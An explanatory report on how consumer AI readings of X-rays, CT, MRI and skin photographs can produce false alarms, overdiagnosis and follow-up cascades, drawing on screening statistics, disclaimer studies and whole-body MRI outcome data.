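# False Alarms, Overdiagnosis and Follow-up Testing When Consumers Use AI to Read Their Medical Images

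## What are false positives, incidental findings and overdiagnosis?

Patients can often get copies of their X-rays, CT scans (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays) and MRI scans (magnetic resonance imaging, which uses magnets and radio waves). Anyone with a phone can also photograph a mole. AI products now interpret these images for the public. A *consumer AI reading* is an interpretation of a medical image that a layperson gets from an AI product without a clinician checking it first. Some products are apps for a single job, such as assessing skin spots. Others are *general-purpose models*, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, which accept images and text but were not built as medical devices.

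A reading can miss disease. It can also raise an alarm over nothing, or over something real that would never have mattered, and this may lead to further tests and treatment. Doctors knew about this problem long before chatbots, mainly from *screening*, which means testing people without symptoms to find disease early. Much of the evidence also comes from screening, including *direct-to-consumer screening*, in which companies sell tests to people without symptoms, usually without a referral from their own doctor. One example is *whole-body MRI*, a scan of most of the body that healthy customers buy to look for hidden disease.

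### False positives and incidental findings

A *false positive* is a reading that reports an abnormality or disease that is not there. To identify one, researchers must compare the reading with a *reference standard*, which may be an expert reading, a biopsy (a tissue sample tested in a laboratory) or a period of follow-up.

False positives are well measured in mammography. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed almost three million screening mammograms from about 900,000 American women. They counted a recall, in which a radiologist calls a woman back, as false if no breast cancer diagnosis followed within a year and before her next screen. On standard digital mammograms, 9.0% of examinations ended in a false recall and 1.2% in a false-positive recommendation for biopsy. The risk grows with repeated screening.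 Over ten years of digital screening, 56% of women screened annually would have at least one false recall, compared with 38% of women screened every second year.

AI models also produce their own kind of false positive, the *fabricated finding*, which papers often call a hallucination. It is an abnormality that a model describes but that the reference reading does not contain.

An *incidental finding* is an abnormality, possibly a real one, on an image taken for another reason. O'Sullivan, Muntinga and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings*, give the example of a patient whose abdominal CT scan after an accident shows a lesion on an adrenal gland, above the kidney. If the lesion is a mass or nodule, usually one without symptoms, doctors call it an *incidentaloma*. (O'Sullivan and colleagues use that word for every incidental abnormality on an image.)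 Pooling earlier reviews, they found incidental abnormalities on 45% of chest CT scans and 22% of brain MRIs, though results varied widely between the underlying studies. Practically none of the adrenal abnormalities were malignant, compared with 42% of those in the breast.

When a healthy person buys a whole-body scan, nobody is looking for anything in particular, so nearly any finding counts as incidental. Much the same is true when someone uploads a knee scan and asks a chatbot whether anything looks wrong.

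Writers often count real but harmless abnormalities as false positives. *A Just Standard*, an ethics paper on brain-imaging research, describes a comparison of two ways of checking scans from 1,000 healthy volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. When radiologists read every scan in full, they reported potentially serious findings in 179 people, 21 of whom proved to have a serious diagnosis. When the radiographers who ran the scanners flagged anything that worried them for a radiologist to check, 18 people had a reported finding, and five of them had a serious diagnosis. The paper counts the remaining 158 and 13 people as false positives, although some of them may have had a real, harmless abnormality. Full reading therefore found 16 more serious conditions but also produced 145 more false positives by the paper's count. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how much the 16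 people benefited from knowing, which these figures don't measure.

### How often an alarm is right

Four quantities describe a reading's performance. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the reading flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it clears, so the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. *Prevalence* is the share of the people examined who have the condition. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is mostly what someone with a worrying result wants to know. It can be calculated from the other three.

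PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 1,000 people get a reading, 1% of them have the disease, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Ten people are ill, and the reading flags nine of them. It also flags 10% of the 990 healthy people, which adds 99 false positives. Only nine of the 108 flags are right, or about 8%. A company could fairly advertise this reading as 90% accurate, even though 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. Negative results are much more reliable, since only one of the 892 people who get one is ill.

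Prevalence does most of the work here. The same reading gives very different results in different groups of 1,000:

| Prevalence | People with the disease | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

A more accurate test produces fewer false positives, but they can still outnumber the true ones when a disease is rare. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 99 who are ill and 999 who are not, so only about 9% of its positive results are correct.

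AI models often attach a confidence level to their answers. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. A model that attached 90% confidence to each flag in the 1% example would be badly calibrated, since only 8% of the flags are correct.

### Many organs, many chances

The calculations so far concern one disease. A whole-body scan, or an open question to a chatbot about a chest CT, involves assessing many structures at once, and each assessment can produce a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is *p* in each of *n* regions, and errors in different regions are independent, the probability that a healthy person gets at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

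If a reader wrongly flags 2% of healthy livers, 2% of healthy kidneys and so on across 15 regions, the chance that a healthy person gets at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. At 5% per region, the chance is more than half.

White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, used the same formula for repeated tests. They collected false-positive rates for eleven screening tests that a US expert panel recommends, including 4.9% for a mammogram and 20.7% for a low-dose CT scan of the lungs. A woman at ordinary risk who follows the panel's advice all her life, and never develops any of the diseases they screen for, has an 85.5% chance of at least one false positive. A man's chance is lower, at 38.9%, mostly because fewer of the tests apply to him.

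All these calculations assume that false alarms occur independently, which is their weakest point. A blurred scan, or a reader inclined to call everything suspicious, will produce several false alarms in the same person. This clustering means fewer people get a false alarm, but the total number of false alarms does not change. In the 15-region example, it is 0.3 per healthy person, or 300 among 1,000 people.

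### Overdiagnosis

*Overdiagnosis* is the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, so treating it cannot help the patient. Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2025), in *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, note that some researchers use the word more broadly, for any diagnosis that does more harm than good, and that people often confuse overdiagnosis with a false positive. A good biopsy can distinguish the two because it shows that the disease is absent in a false positive and present in an overdiagnosis.

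From the mid-2000s, hospitals in Taiwan promoted low-dose CT scans for lung cancer to the general public, including women, fewer than 5% of whom smoke. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, examined the national cancer registry from 2004 to 2018. They reasoned that if scans catch dangerous cancers early, early-stage cases should rise and late-stage cases should then fall. Early-stage cancer in women rose from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000, but late-stage cancer did not fall (18.7 and then 19.3), and the death rate barely changed, from 17 to 16. Lung operations on women rose from roughly 800 a year in 2000 to 8,000 in 2018. Gao and colleagues estimate that screening overdiagnosed between 7,000 and 12,000 women. Similarly, thyroid screening in South Korea was followed by a 15-fold rise in cancer diagnoses and no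 fall in deaths, according to Kierans, Hentel and colleagues (2026), in *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program*.

Xu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LDCT screening for lung cancer in East Asian never-smokers*, dispute the size of the Taiwanese estimate. They argue that population trends overstate overdiagnosis because true risk may be rising while better drugs hold deaths down, and they point to growing fine-particle pollution in Taiwan. Gao and colleagues describe the island's air as improving, but their argument does not depend on this. If more people were really developing cancer, late-stage cancer should rise too, unless screening happened to catch just enough of the new cases early to stop late-stage cancer from rising. That is possible but would require an unlikely coincidence. Xu and colleagues accept that part of the rise in diagnoses is overdiagnosis, but dispute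 how much.

The risk of overdiagnosis also depends on who gets the scan. *Screening for lung cancer*, a review of eight randomized trials in high-risk people, estimated with low certainty that about 7% of the cancers detected by CT were overdiagnosed.

Detecting overdiagnosis usually takes population data, such as a national registry, because a doctor looking at a small early cancer cannot tell whether it would have killed the patient or stayed harmless for thirty years. Once the cancer is treated, nobody can find out. A woman whose life was saved by the operation and a woman who never needed it are both alive and well afterwards, and both have good reason to thank the surgeon. Overdiagnosis can be confirmed in an individual only in the rare case where the patient leaves the disease untreated and dies of something else before any symptom appears. Gao and colleagues describe the perverse result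 that a screening programme with more overdiagnosis also has more grateful survivors to recommend it.

*Lead time*, the interval by which screening brings a diagnosis forward, also distorts survival statistics. The US National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the hypothetical example of a man who learns at 67 that he has lung cancer and dies at 70. If a scan had found the cancer at 60 and he had still died at 70, he would count as a five-year survivor despite living no longer. Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates too, because people with harmless cancers do not die of them. In Taiwan, five-year survival among women with lung cancer rose from 18% to 40% in nine years while deaths stayed nearly level.

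Lead time also makes overdiagnosis hard to measure. A new screening programme finds some cases earlier than they would otherwise have surfaced, so diagnoses rise at first even if there is no overdiagnosis. Only the excess that isn't offset by fewer diagnoses in later years is overdiagnosis. A trial would need a control group that was never screened and more than two decades of follow-up to measure it cleanly, and no breast-screening trial has both, according to *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*. Published estimates for breast cancer therefore range from under 5% to around 50%.

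### Why a better reader does not cure both

Greater accuracy reduces false positives, but it can increase overdiagnosis, because a more accurate reader also finds more harmless disease. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that when radiologists in Danish breast screening began reading with AI assistance, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screens, while cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. The share of tumours measuring a centimetre or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%. Finding the extra cancers presumably extended some women's lives and gave others a diagnosis with no benefit, but detection rates do not distinguish between the two groups.

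*Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of a Swedish randomized trial that found a similar difference in detection, with 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. These AI systems assisted radiologists in organised programmes, so the results illustrate the principle but don't measure how well a general-purpose chatbot reads images for a layperson using it alone.

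### From finding to cascade

A *cascade* is the chain of visits, tests and treatments that one finding sets off. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example in which an unusual feature on a heart tracing leads to a stress test and then to a catheter in the heart's arteries, which turn out to be healthy.

In imaging, for example, a man's chest scan may show a small lung nodule. He calls his doctor, who orders a second scan some months later to see whether the nodule has grown. If it has not, he may need no more tests, though he will have spent months waiting. If it has grown, or if he or his doctor would rather not wait, a specialist may take a biopsy with a needle through the chest wall, which occasionally collapses the lung. The sample may show a scar, which means the nodule was a false alarm. If it shows cancer, he will probably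 have surgery, whether or not the cancer would have killed him. If the result is unclear, he will have repeat scans and the worry that goes with them, and Piessens and colleagues note that such surveillance often ends in treatment anyway.

Most false alarms do not lead to an invasive procedure, but a national screening programme can produce so many that the total harm is not trivial. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* modelled such a programme and estimated 3.3 million false positives a year, 260,000 invasive procedures on people with benign disease, and 1,000 complications. Roughly one false alarm in thirteen led to a procedure, and few procedures caused complications.

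Ganguli and colleagues surveyed 376 American internists, and nearly all had experienced a cascade. About 91% recalled a cascade that uncovered something important and treatable, and 94% recalled one that did not, but cascades that did not were about twice as likely to come up every month. 87% of the doctors said cascades had harmed their patients, most often through distress, the burden of treatment or cost. The survey relied on doctors' recollections and had a 45% response rate. Among doctors who had followed up their most recent incidental finding, a fifth gave the patient's request as a reason, which is directly relevant to consumer AI readings.

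The distress may not last. *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Korbmacher-Böttcher, Bamberg and colleagues, 2022) followed 212 German volunteers for four years after a whole-body MRI and found no significant difference in depression or stress between the 50 who had received an incidental finding and the rest. The group was small and rather health-conscious, and the study cannot rule out serious distress in a few of them.

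### Symptoms change the balance

Disease is more common among people with symptoms than among people without them, so an alarm is more likely to be right. In the table above, raising the prevalence from 1% to 30% raises the PPV from 8% to 79%. People with symptoms also have more to gain, since treatment may relieve an illness that is already harming them, and more to lose from a false all-clear that keeps them from seeking care. A disease that is causing symptoms is, by definition, not an overdiagnosis. Incidental findings remain a risk. For example, a spine MRI for back pain may reveal an unrelated lump to investigate.

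Healthy people can benefit from screening, but few do. According to the National Cancer Institute, more than 1,300 women in their fifties need mammography to save one life. Xu and colleagues cite a model in which 353 people with a heavy smoking history need lung screening to prevent one death, compared with 6,162 people of average risk who have never smoked. Everyone screened risks a false alarm, whether or not they benefit.

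Many consumer AI readings probably fall between the two cases, because the person has symptoms but a radiologist has already reported the scan as normal. Suppose 1,000 people have scans, 10% are ill, and the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The radiologist clears 820 people, ten of whom are ill, so prevalence in this group is about 1.2%. If all 820 then upload their scans to an AI model that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently of the radiologist, it will flag nine of the ten missed patients and 81 healthy people. Nine in ten alarms would be false, and the proportion would be higher if the model tended to miss the same faint lesions as the radiologist.

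## How do laypeople get AI readings of their medical images?

People get AI readings of their images in five main ways. The most important difference is whether a clinician sees the result before the customer does, because a clinician can dismiss a false alarm before it worries anyone.

| Route | What the person supplies | Does a clinician check the AI's result first? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Screenshots, photographs or scan files | No |
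| Health feature linked to medical records | Access to test results, visit notes and other records | No, though clinicians wrote many of the records |
| Skin-photograph app | A photograph of a mole or spot | Usually not |
| Screening company that uses AI on its own scans | A visit to the company's scanner | Normally yes, a radiologist |
| AI add-on to a mammogram | An extra fee | Normally yes, a radiologist |

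The simplest route is a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, all ChatGPT models accept images on free and paid plans, and people using a phone's browser can attach a photo without signing in. Someone can photograph an X-ray on a screen, ask whether anything looks wrong and soon have an answer. The image can also be an ordinary photo. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) quotes a dentist, Andrew Elnazir, whose patients sometimes arrive expecting a lot of dental work because they showed a chatbot a photo of their teeth. Elnazir said the AI may mistake a harmless stain for a cavity.

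Some companies have built services specifically for scans. One of these services, Ask AI, lets patients submit their original hospital files and ask questions such as "What abnormalities are present?" Its advertisement on Product Hunt, a website for new products, lists a radiologist's opinion as an optional extra.

Skin apps assess a photograph of a mole or spot for signs of cancer. Some also offer a dermatologist's opinion, and regulators treat some as medical devices. Tanatarova reports that Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago, tested ten skin apps in 2026 and that none met benchmarks for accurately identifying worrying spots. An app could fail by missing cancers, raising false alarms or both. Dutch researchers have studied how much medical care users of one skin app later received.

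The last two routes are through scan providers. Companies that sell whole-body scans may use AI to help find or measure abnormalities, and some American imaging centres offer women an AI analysis of their mammogram for a fee. A radiologist normally issues the report, so neither is strictly a consumer AI reading. Customers can still get a false alarm, but a radiologist will usually have considered the finding and left it in the report. Customers who receive copies of their scans can also upload them to a chatbot.

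### What companies invite people to do

OpenAI presents ChatGPT's health feature as a way to understand information patients already have. It introduced the feature to a small group in January 2026 and announced a wider US release that July in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Users can connect medical records from supported US hospitals and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health and fitness data. ChatGPT can then compare a new test result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), describes the feature as supporting medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

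Microsoft and Amazon offer similar health chatbots, according to Healthcare Dive. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* notes that Anthropic's Claude and an assistant from the hospital software company Epic can connect to some users' records.

*Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for the feature, lists the contents of linked medical records as lab results, visit summaries and clinical history. For someone who has had an MRI, that would normally mean the radiologist's written report rather than the images. ChatGPT may explain the report badly, but a radiologist has already looked at the images and decided which abnormalities to mention. If the user also uploads the images, the AI can add findings of its own.

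OpenAI warns in its image FAQ that ChatGPT "is not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans". ChatGPT will often interpret them anyway, as the tests described below show.

Elon Musk has encouraged people to use Grok, which his company xAI develops, to read their medical images. In October 2024 he invited people to submit X-rays, MRI scans and other medical images to Grok, calling it "already quite accurate". AuntMinnie's *Elon Musk invites submission of medical images to xAI's Grok* reports that the post had 39.3 million views by the next day. Rogelberg's *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X* (2026) describes a video that Musk reposted in January 2026 with the words "Try it!" In the video, he promised that Grok would provide "a medical diagnosis" from an uploaded X-ray or MRI, and said he had seen Grok do better than doctors. IBTimes UK's *You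 Can Just Take a Picture* (2026) reports that in February he told people to photograph their medical data or upload the file for a second opinion.

Musk also wanted to collect images for training Grok. His invitations did not fit well with xAI's own instructions. After the first invitation, Fast Company Middle East found a notice on Grok's website asking users not to share any personal information. In February 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Grok's answers to questions about uploading health details strongly advised against it.

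Users replied to Musk with stories of Grok spotting things their doctors had missed. Doctors replied with examples of Grok's errors, including one in which it identified a harmless breast cyst on a mammogram as testicles. People post the most striking cases, so these stories do not show how often Grok is right.

### How many people do it

Surveys measure how many people ask AI about their health, and some cover test results, but they rarely measure how many people ask about medical images. The best American figures for 2026 come from two polls. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed in June.

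| What people reported | Share of US adults | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots for health | 34% | Pew Research Center |
| Used AI for health advice in the past year | 32% | KFF |
| Use chatbots to help understand lab results | 20% | Pew Research Center |
| Used AI to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses | 19% | KFF |
| Have put personal medical information into an AI tool | 13% | KFF |
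| Have given an AI tool a scan, X-ray or skin photograph | Not measured | |

The two polls agree closely even though their questions differ. The 13% figure comes closest to measuring image uploads, but it includes people who pasted in blood results or a doctor's notes. It may also leave out some people who photographed a mole and did not think of the picture as medical information. As an illustration, if a tenth of that 13% had uploaded an image, that would be more than three million Americans, but the true share could be much higher or lower.

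The Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire mentions scans once, in a question about healthcare providers. Of the people asked, 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI is analysing their X-rays or MRI images.

Use of AI for health information is growing quickly. A second poll by KFF (2026), published in June, found that 29% of adults use it at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. OpenAI counted more than 230 million people worldwide asking ChatGPT about health each week in January 2026 and more than 300 million in July. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put daily users with healthcare questions above 40 million. These totals include people comparing insurance plans, and OpenAI does not give a separate figure for images.

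The reasons people gave KFF for using AI for health help explain why they might show it a scan. Among these users, 28% said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. About one in five could not afford to see a provider, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. These cost and access problems would also make it harder for them to have a false alarm checked.

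### What is lost between the hospital and the chatbot

People who ask a chatbot to read their CT or MRI examination often send a few screenshots, but the full examination can contain hundreds of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. Hospitals store these images in a format called DICOM, which also records details such as the thickness of each slice and the true size of each pixel. A radiologist scrolls through the slices, adjusts the contrast, compares them with earlier scans and knows why the doctor ordered the examination.

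Scrolling through a lung scan helps prevent a blood vessel from being mistaken for a nodule. In a single slice, a vessel seen end-on can look like a small round nodule, but on the neighbouring slices it continues as a tube, while a nodule soon disappears. An AI model that receives only one slice cannot make this check and may report a nodule that isn't there.

A screenshot of a CT scan also loses contrast information. CT measures how strongly each point in the body absorbs X-rays, on a scale where air is about −1,000, water is 0 and dense bone can exceed 1,000. People cannot distinguish so many shades of grey at once, so the radiologist chooses a range to display, called a *window*. A common window for soft tissue runs from −160 to 240, and everything below −160 appears black. That includes most of the lung, so a faint, hazy nodule may not be visible. The radiologist can bring it back by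 changing the window, but this can't be done from a screenshot.

A screenshot may also lose the scale. Doctors decide how to follow up a lung nodule largely by its size in millimetres, which nobody can measure reliably without the scale. ChatGPT adds to the problem because, according to OpenAI's FAQ, it resizes images before analysing them and ignores their metadata.

Earlier scans can show that a lump has not changed in five years and is probably harmless, but without them the lump looks new. Knowing why the scan was done also helps a radiologist judge how seriously to take a doubtful shadow.

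Finally, the user chooses which images to send. A worried person may well pick the slice that looks strangest, which would make a false alarm more likely, or may leave out the slice that shows the disease. No survey describes how people choose.

Some products can now avoid part of this loss. ChatGPT's image feature accepts only ordinary picture formats (PNG, JPEG and still GIF), but Ask AI can take full DICOM studies, as can a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs. HotHardware's *Claude AI Reviewed An MRI And Challenged A Doctor's Diagnosis* describes a software developer, Antoine, who gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a 266-megabyte package of several hundred shoulder images. His only instruction was "right shoulder pain for 2 to 3 weeks". About an hour later he had a report that the tendon appeared intact, although the radiologist had diagnosed a partial tear.

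Here the AI's reading was less alarming than the radiologist's, and the disagreement alone does not establish which was right. The case does show that a patient with some technical skill can now give an AI the whole examination, although the model still had only one line about his symptoms.

### Do the answers carry a warning?

A warning might lead people to check an AI reading before acting on it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested how often models provide one. The study used 500 written patient questions and 500 each of three kinds of image: mammograms ranging from normal to highly suspicious, chest X-rays (half normal, half showing pneumonia) and photographs of skin conditions (half benign, half malignant).

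Between February and April 2025, the researchers submitted each item three times to models released from 2022 onwards. They paired the images with questions a patient might ask, such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count.

The share of answers to written questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. For answers about images, Sharma and colleagues report a fall from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models.

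The last figure does not match the reported rates for individual models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 never added a disclaimer to an image answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only for 3.1% of skin photographs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added one for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average across the four models and three image types is about 10%, compared with about 20% for the 2023 models. By this measure disclaimers halved, though they had almost disappeared from three of the four newest models. The change is clearest in OpenAI's models, whose disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 34% with GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 to 11.7% with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and zero with the November version.

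Models added disclaimers less often to low-risk images, such as normal X-rays, than to images showing disease or suspicious features. More accurate models also tended to add fewer disclaimers. The researchers accessed the models through the interface for software developers, so the results exclude any standing notice that a consumer app displays beside the conversation.

Later research suggests that models still give fewer warnings with images than with text. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, on questions about back pain through a web browser in November 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of 250 text answers but only 28% of 50 answers about images. The image answers covered just five deliberately difficult cases, three of which required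 a radiology report, a format that may discourage disclaimers. The study also counted advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, which helps explain why its rates are higher than those of Sharma and colleagues.

Older models sometimes included warnings, even under a strict definition. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays from children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 60.0% of Claude's. Disclaimers for mammograms fell to zero in the same model family as GPT-4o, so the type of image or the wording of the question probably makes a large difference.

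Advice to see a doctor is much more common than an explicit disclaimer, at least in text. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. Such advice protects someone whose AI reading has missed a disease, but after a false alarm it can start a cascade of follow-up tests.

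## What does whole-body screening find when healthy people pay for it?

Healthy people who ask an AI model to look for anything wrong on a scan want much the same thing as customers of whole-body MRI companies, whose scans are read by radiologists. The radiologists' findings in these customers are therefore the closest measured comparison. An AI model that read the scans exactly as radiologists do would report just as many findings, and any errors of its own would be in addition to these.

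Prenuvo, the American market leader, charges $2,499 for a scan, according to MedCity News' *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans' Medical Benefits* (2026). Its chief executive told Axios that the company had completed 150,000 scans since 2018. Very few studies have followed paying customers to check whether the findings were right.

### What Prescan's customers learned

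*Health outcomes and experiences of direct-to-consumer high-intensity screening* (Hommes, Klatte and colleagues, 2020) studied 3,603 Dutch customers of the company Prescan who visited one of six clinics, four in Germany and two in the Netherlands, between July 2014 and March 2016. They had MRI scans of the brain, neck, abdomen and pelvis, a lung-function test, a heart tracing, a heart ultrasound and a stress test on an exercise bicycle. The package did not include a dedicated MRI scan of the chest.

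The average age in the follow-up sample was 60. Two-thirds of the customers who answered the question (283 of 431) said physical complaints were a reason for booking, although Hommes and colleagues call the customers asymptomatic in their conclusion. Many customers had complaints, so real disease was probably more common among them than among people who feel entirely well.

In 461 customers (12.8%), the radiologists or cardiologists saw something they thought a doctor should assess within three months. The researchers had complete data for 402 of these people, who had 79 heart findings and 381 MRI findings. The MRI findings included 153 tumours. The radiologists suspected that 19 were malignant and 107 were benign, and they were unsure about the other 27. Other common findings were narrowed neck arteries and enlarged prostates.

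| What became of the MRI findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Radiologist advised a consultation within three months | 381 |
| No consultation during the study | 156 |
| Consultation begun but not completed | 29 |
| Consultation completed | 196 |
| Doctors accepted the finding | 152 |
| Treatment started | 69 |
| Monitoring only | 40 |
| Malignant tumour | 19 |

Doctors rejected 44 of the 196 findings they fully assessed, and in half of those cases a repeat scan did not show the abnormality. Of the 152 findings they accepted, 43 needed neither treatment nor monitoring. Radiologists had suspected that 19 tumours were malignant, and 19 cancers were confirmed, but the paper does not establish that they were the same tumours.

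The 19 cancers amount to 0.5% of customers, which is a minimum because many findings went unchecked. If cancer was as common among all 381 findings as among the 196 that doctors fully assessed, there were about 37 cancers, or 1% of customers. The true number was probably lower than 37, since people are more likely to follow up an alarming finding than a mild one. When a finding went unchecked, it was usually because the customer decided not to see a doctor. A radiologist who co-wrote the study later reviewed these cases and judged that about four in five had warranted a consultation.

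The 12.8% referral rate is also a minimum because it leaves out many of the less urgent alarms. The researchers excluded customers whom radiologists told to have a finding checked three months to a year later.

Seven weeks after the scan, or once their follow-up had finished, 72% of customers said the scan had reassured them and 83% said it had given them insight into their health. Another 5.0% felt insecure about their health, 6.2% worried about it more, and five of 708 regretted taking part. These percentages include customers with and without a worrying finding. Among customers with a referral, the share who rated their own health as good rose from 69% to 82%.

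These results include very few of the customers without a referral. The researchers excluded 2,610 of them for buying extra tests, such as a CT scan or a colonoscopy, and only 363 of the rest completed the follow-up. Nobody checked whether people who got the all-clear later developed cancer.

Prescan commissioned the study from TNO, a Dutch public research organisation, and collected the data itself. One author worked for Prescan. TNO audited a sample of the data, partly by repeating interviews with 23 customers. The researchers had no medical records and relied on what customers said in telephone interviews. These limitations don't make the counts wrong, but they are reasons for caution about the paper's conclusion that screening detects treatable disease "without causing psychological distress".

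### Why the published rates differ so much

In their 2026 review, Kierans and colleagues report that whole-body MRI detects cancer in 1–2% of people without symptoms and produces incidental findings in up to 97%. Estimates of the share of people who need further tests vary much more, from about one in ten to two in three.

Rates of abnormal findings differ between studies mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a finding. According to Kierans and colleagues, about half of people in their forties have small bright spots on a brain MRI, and 50–60% have wear in the spine. Neither needs follow-up in someone without symptoms. Studies that count these changes will find that nearly everyone is abnormal, while studies that count only findings a doctor should see soon, like the Dutch one, will report much lower figures.

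*Whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (WB-MRI) for cancer screening in asymptomatic subjects* (Zugni, Padhani and colleagues, 2020) pooled 12 studies covering 6,214 scans. About 95% of people had an abnormal finding, 30% had one that needed further investigation, 1.8% had a suspected cancer and 1.1% had a confirmed cancer. The last two figures come from different sets of studies, so they can't be used to calculate the share of suspected cancers that were confirmed. The largest study reported 62 suspected cancers but did not report how many were confirmed.

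That same study, of 2,500 German volunteers, contributed 787 of the 999 people who needed further investigation, so the pooled 30% figure mostly reflects how one research team classified its findings. A more recent review of ten studies and about 9,000 people found that 12% needed more tests, according to CFPCLearn's *Whole-Body MRI for Cancer Screening*, an evidence summary for Canadian family doctors.

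Small studies produce the most extreme results. Tarnoki, Tarnoki and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical value of whole-body magnetic resonance imaging in health screening*, scanned 22 health-conscious managers and recommended further tests for 15 (68%). Because the sample was so small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 84%. The most common finding was hydrocele, a collection of fluid around the testicle, found in 11 of the 18 men.

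The results also depend on the type of scan. In a 2019 review described by Kierans and colleagues, 13.4% of people had critical findings and another 13.9% had findings of uncertain importance. Both were more common when the scan included the heart and arteries or the colon. Some centres inject a contrast dye, which makes certain tumours easier to see. In the German study, 15% of the findings that needed follow-up or treatment appeared only on images taken with the dye. Most of these were in the breast, and nobody established how many of the extra findings were real disease.

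Whole-body scans find more in older people. *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs* (Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists at Prenuvo found something needing prompt follow-up in 1.8% of customers aged 18 to 24 and 14.6% of those aged 75 or over. The share with findings suspicious for cancer rose from 0.5% to 7.5% between the same age groups. A clinic with older customers will therefore report more cancers even if its scanners and radiologists are no better.

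Finally, Hommes and colleagues contacted customers after about seven weeks. Longer follow-up would give a better count of diagnoses that take months to reach and of cancers that the scan missed.

### The newest results

Datta and colleagues, who all work for Prenuvo, analysed reports on 81,786 customers scanned between January 2024 and June 2025. Radiologists graded each finding from 1 to 5 on a scale the company developed. About 61% of customers had at least one finding of grade 3 or higher, most often in the spine, liver or thyroid. Only 4.5% had a grade 4 finding, which calls for timely diagnostic tests, and 0.3% had a grade 5 finding, which is urgent.

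Datta and colleagues conclude that only about 5% of customers need a diagnostic work-up. However, about 56% of customers had a grade 3 finding as their most serious result, which means they should discuss it with a doctor. If one in ten of those discussions led to a test, the number of people having tests would more than double. The researchers did not follow anyone after the scan, so they do not know how many people had tests.

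An earlier set of Prenuvo results looked quite different. Applied Radiology's *Prenuvo Shares Early Results from Whole-Body MRI Trial, Highlighting Preventive Potential* describes more than 3,000 patients scanned in 2022 and 2023, of whom 93% had a previously undiagnosed finding. Radiologists classified 29% of these as needing follow-up or treatment. The company's customers are unlikely to have become so much healthier in two years, and the new grading scale probably explains most of the difference. (Kierans and colleagues attribute the 93% and 29% to a separate Prenuvo study of 1,011 people, apparently by mistake.)

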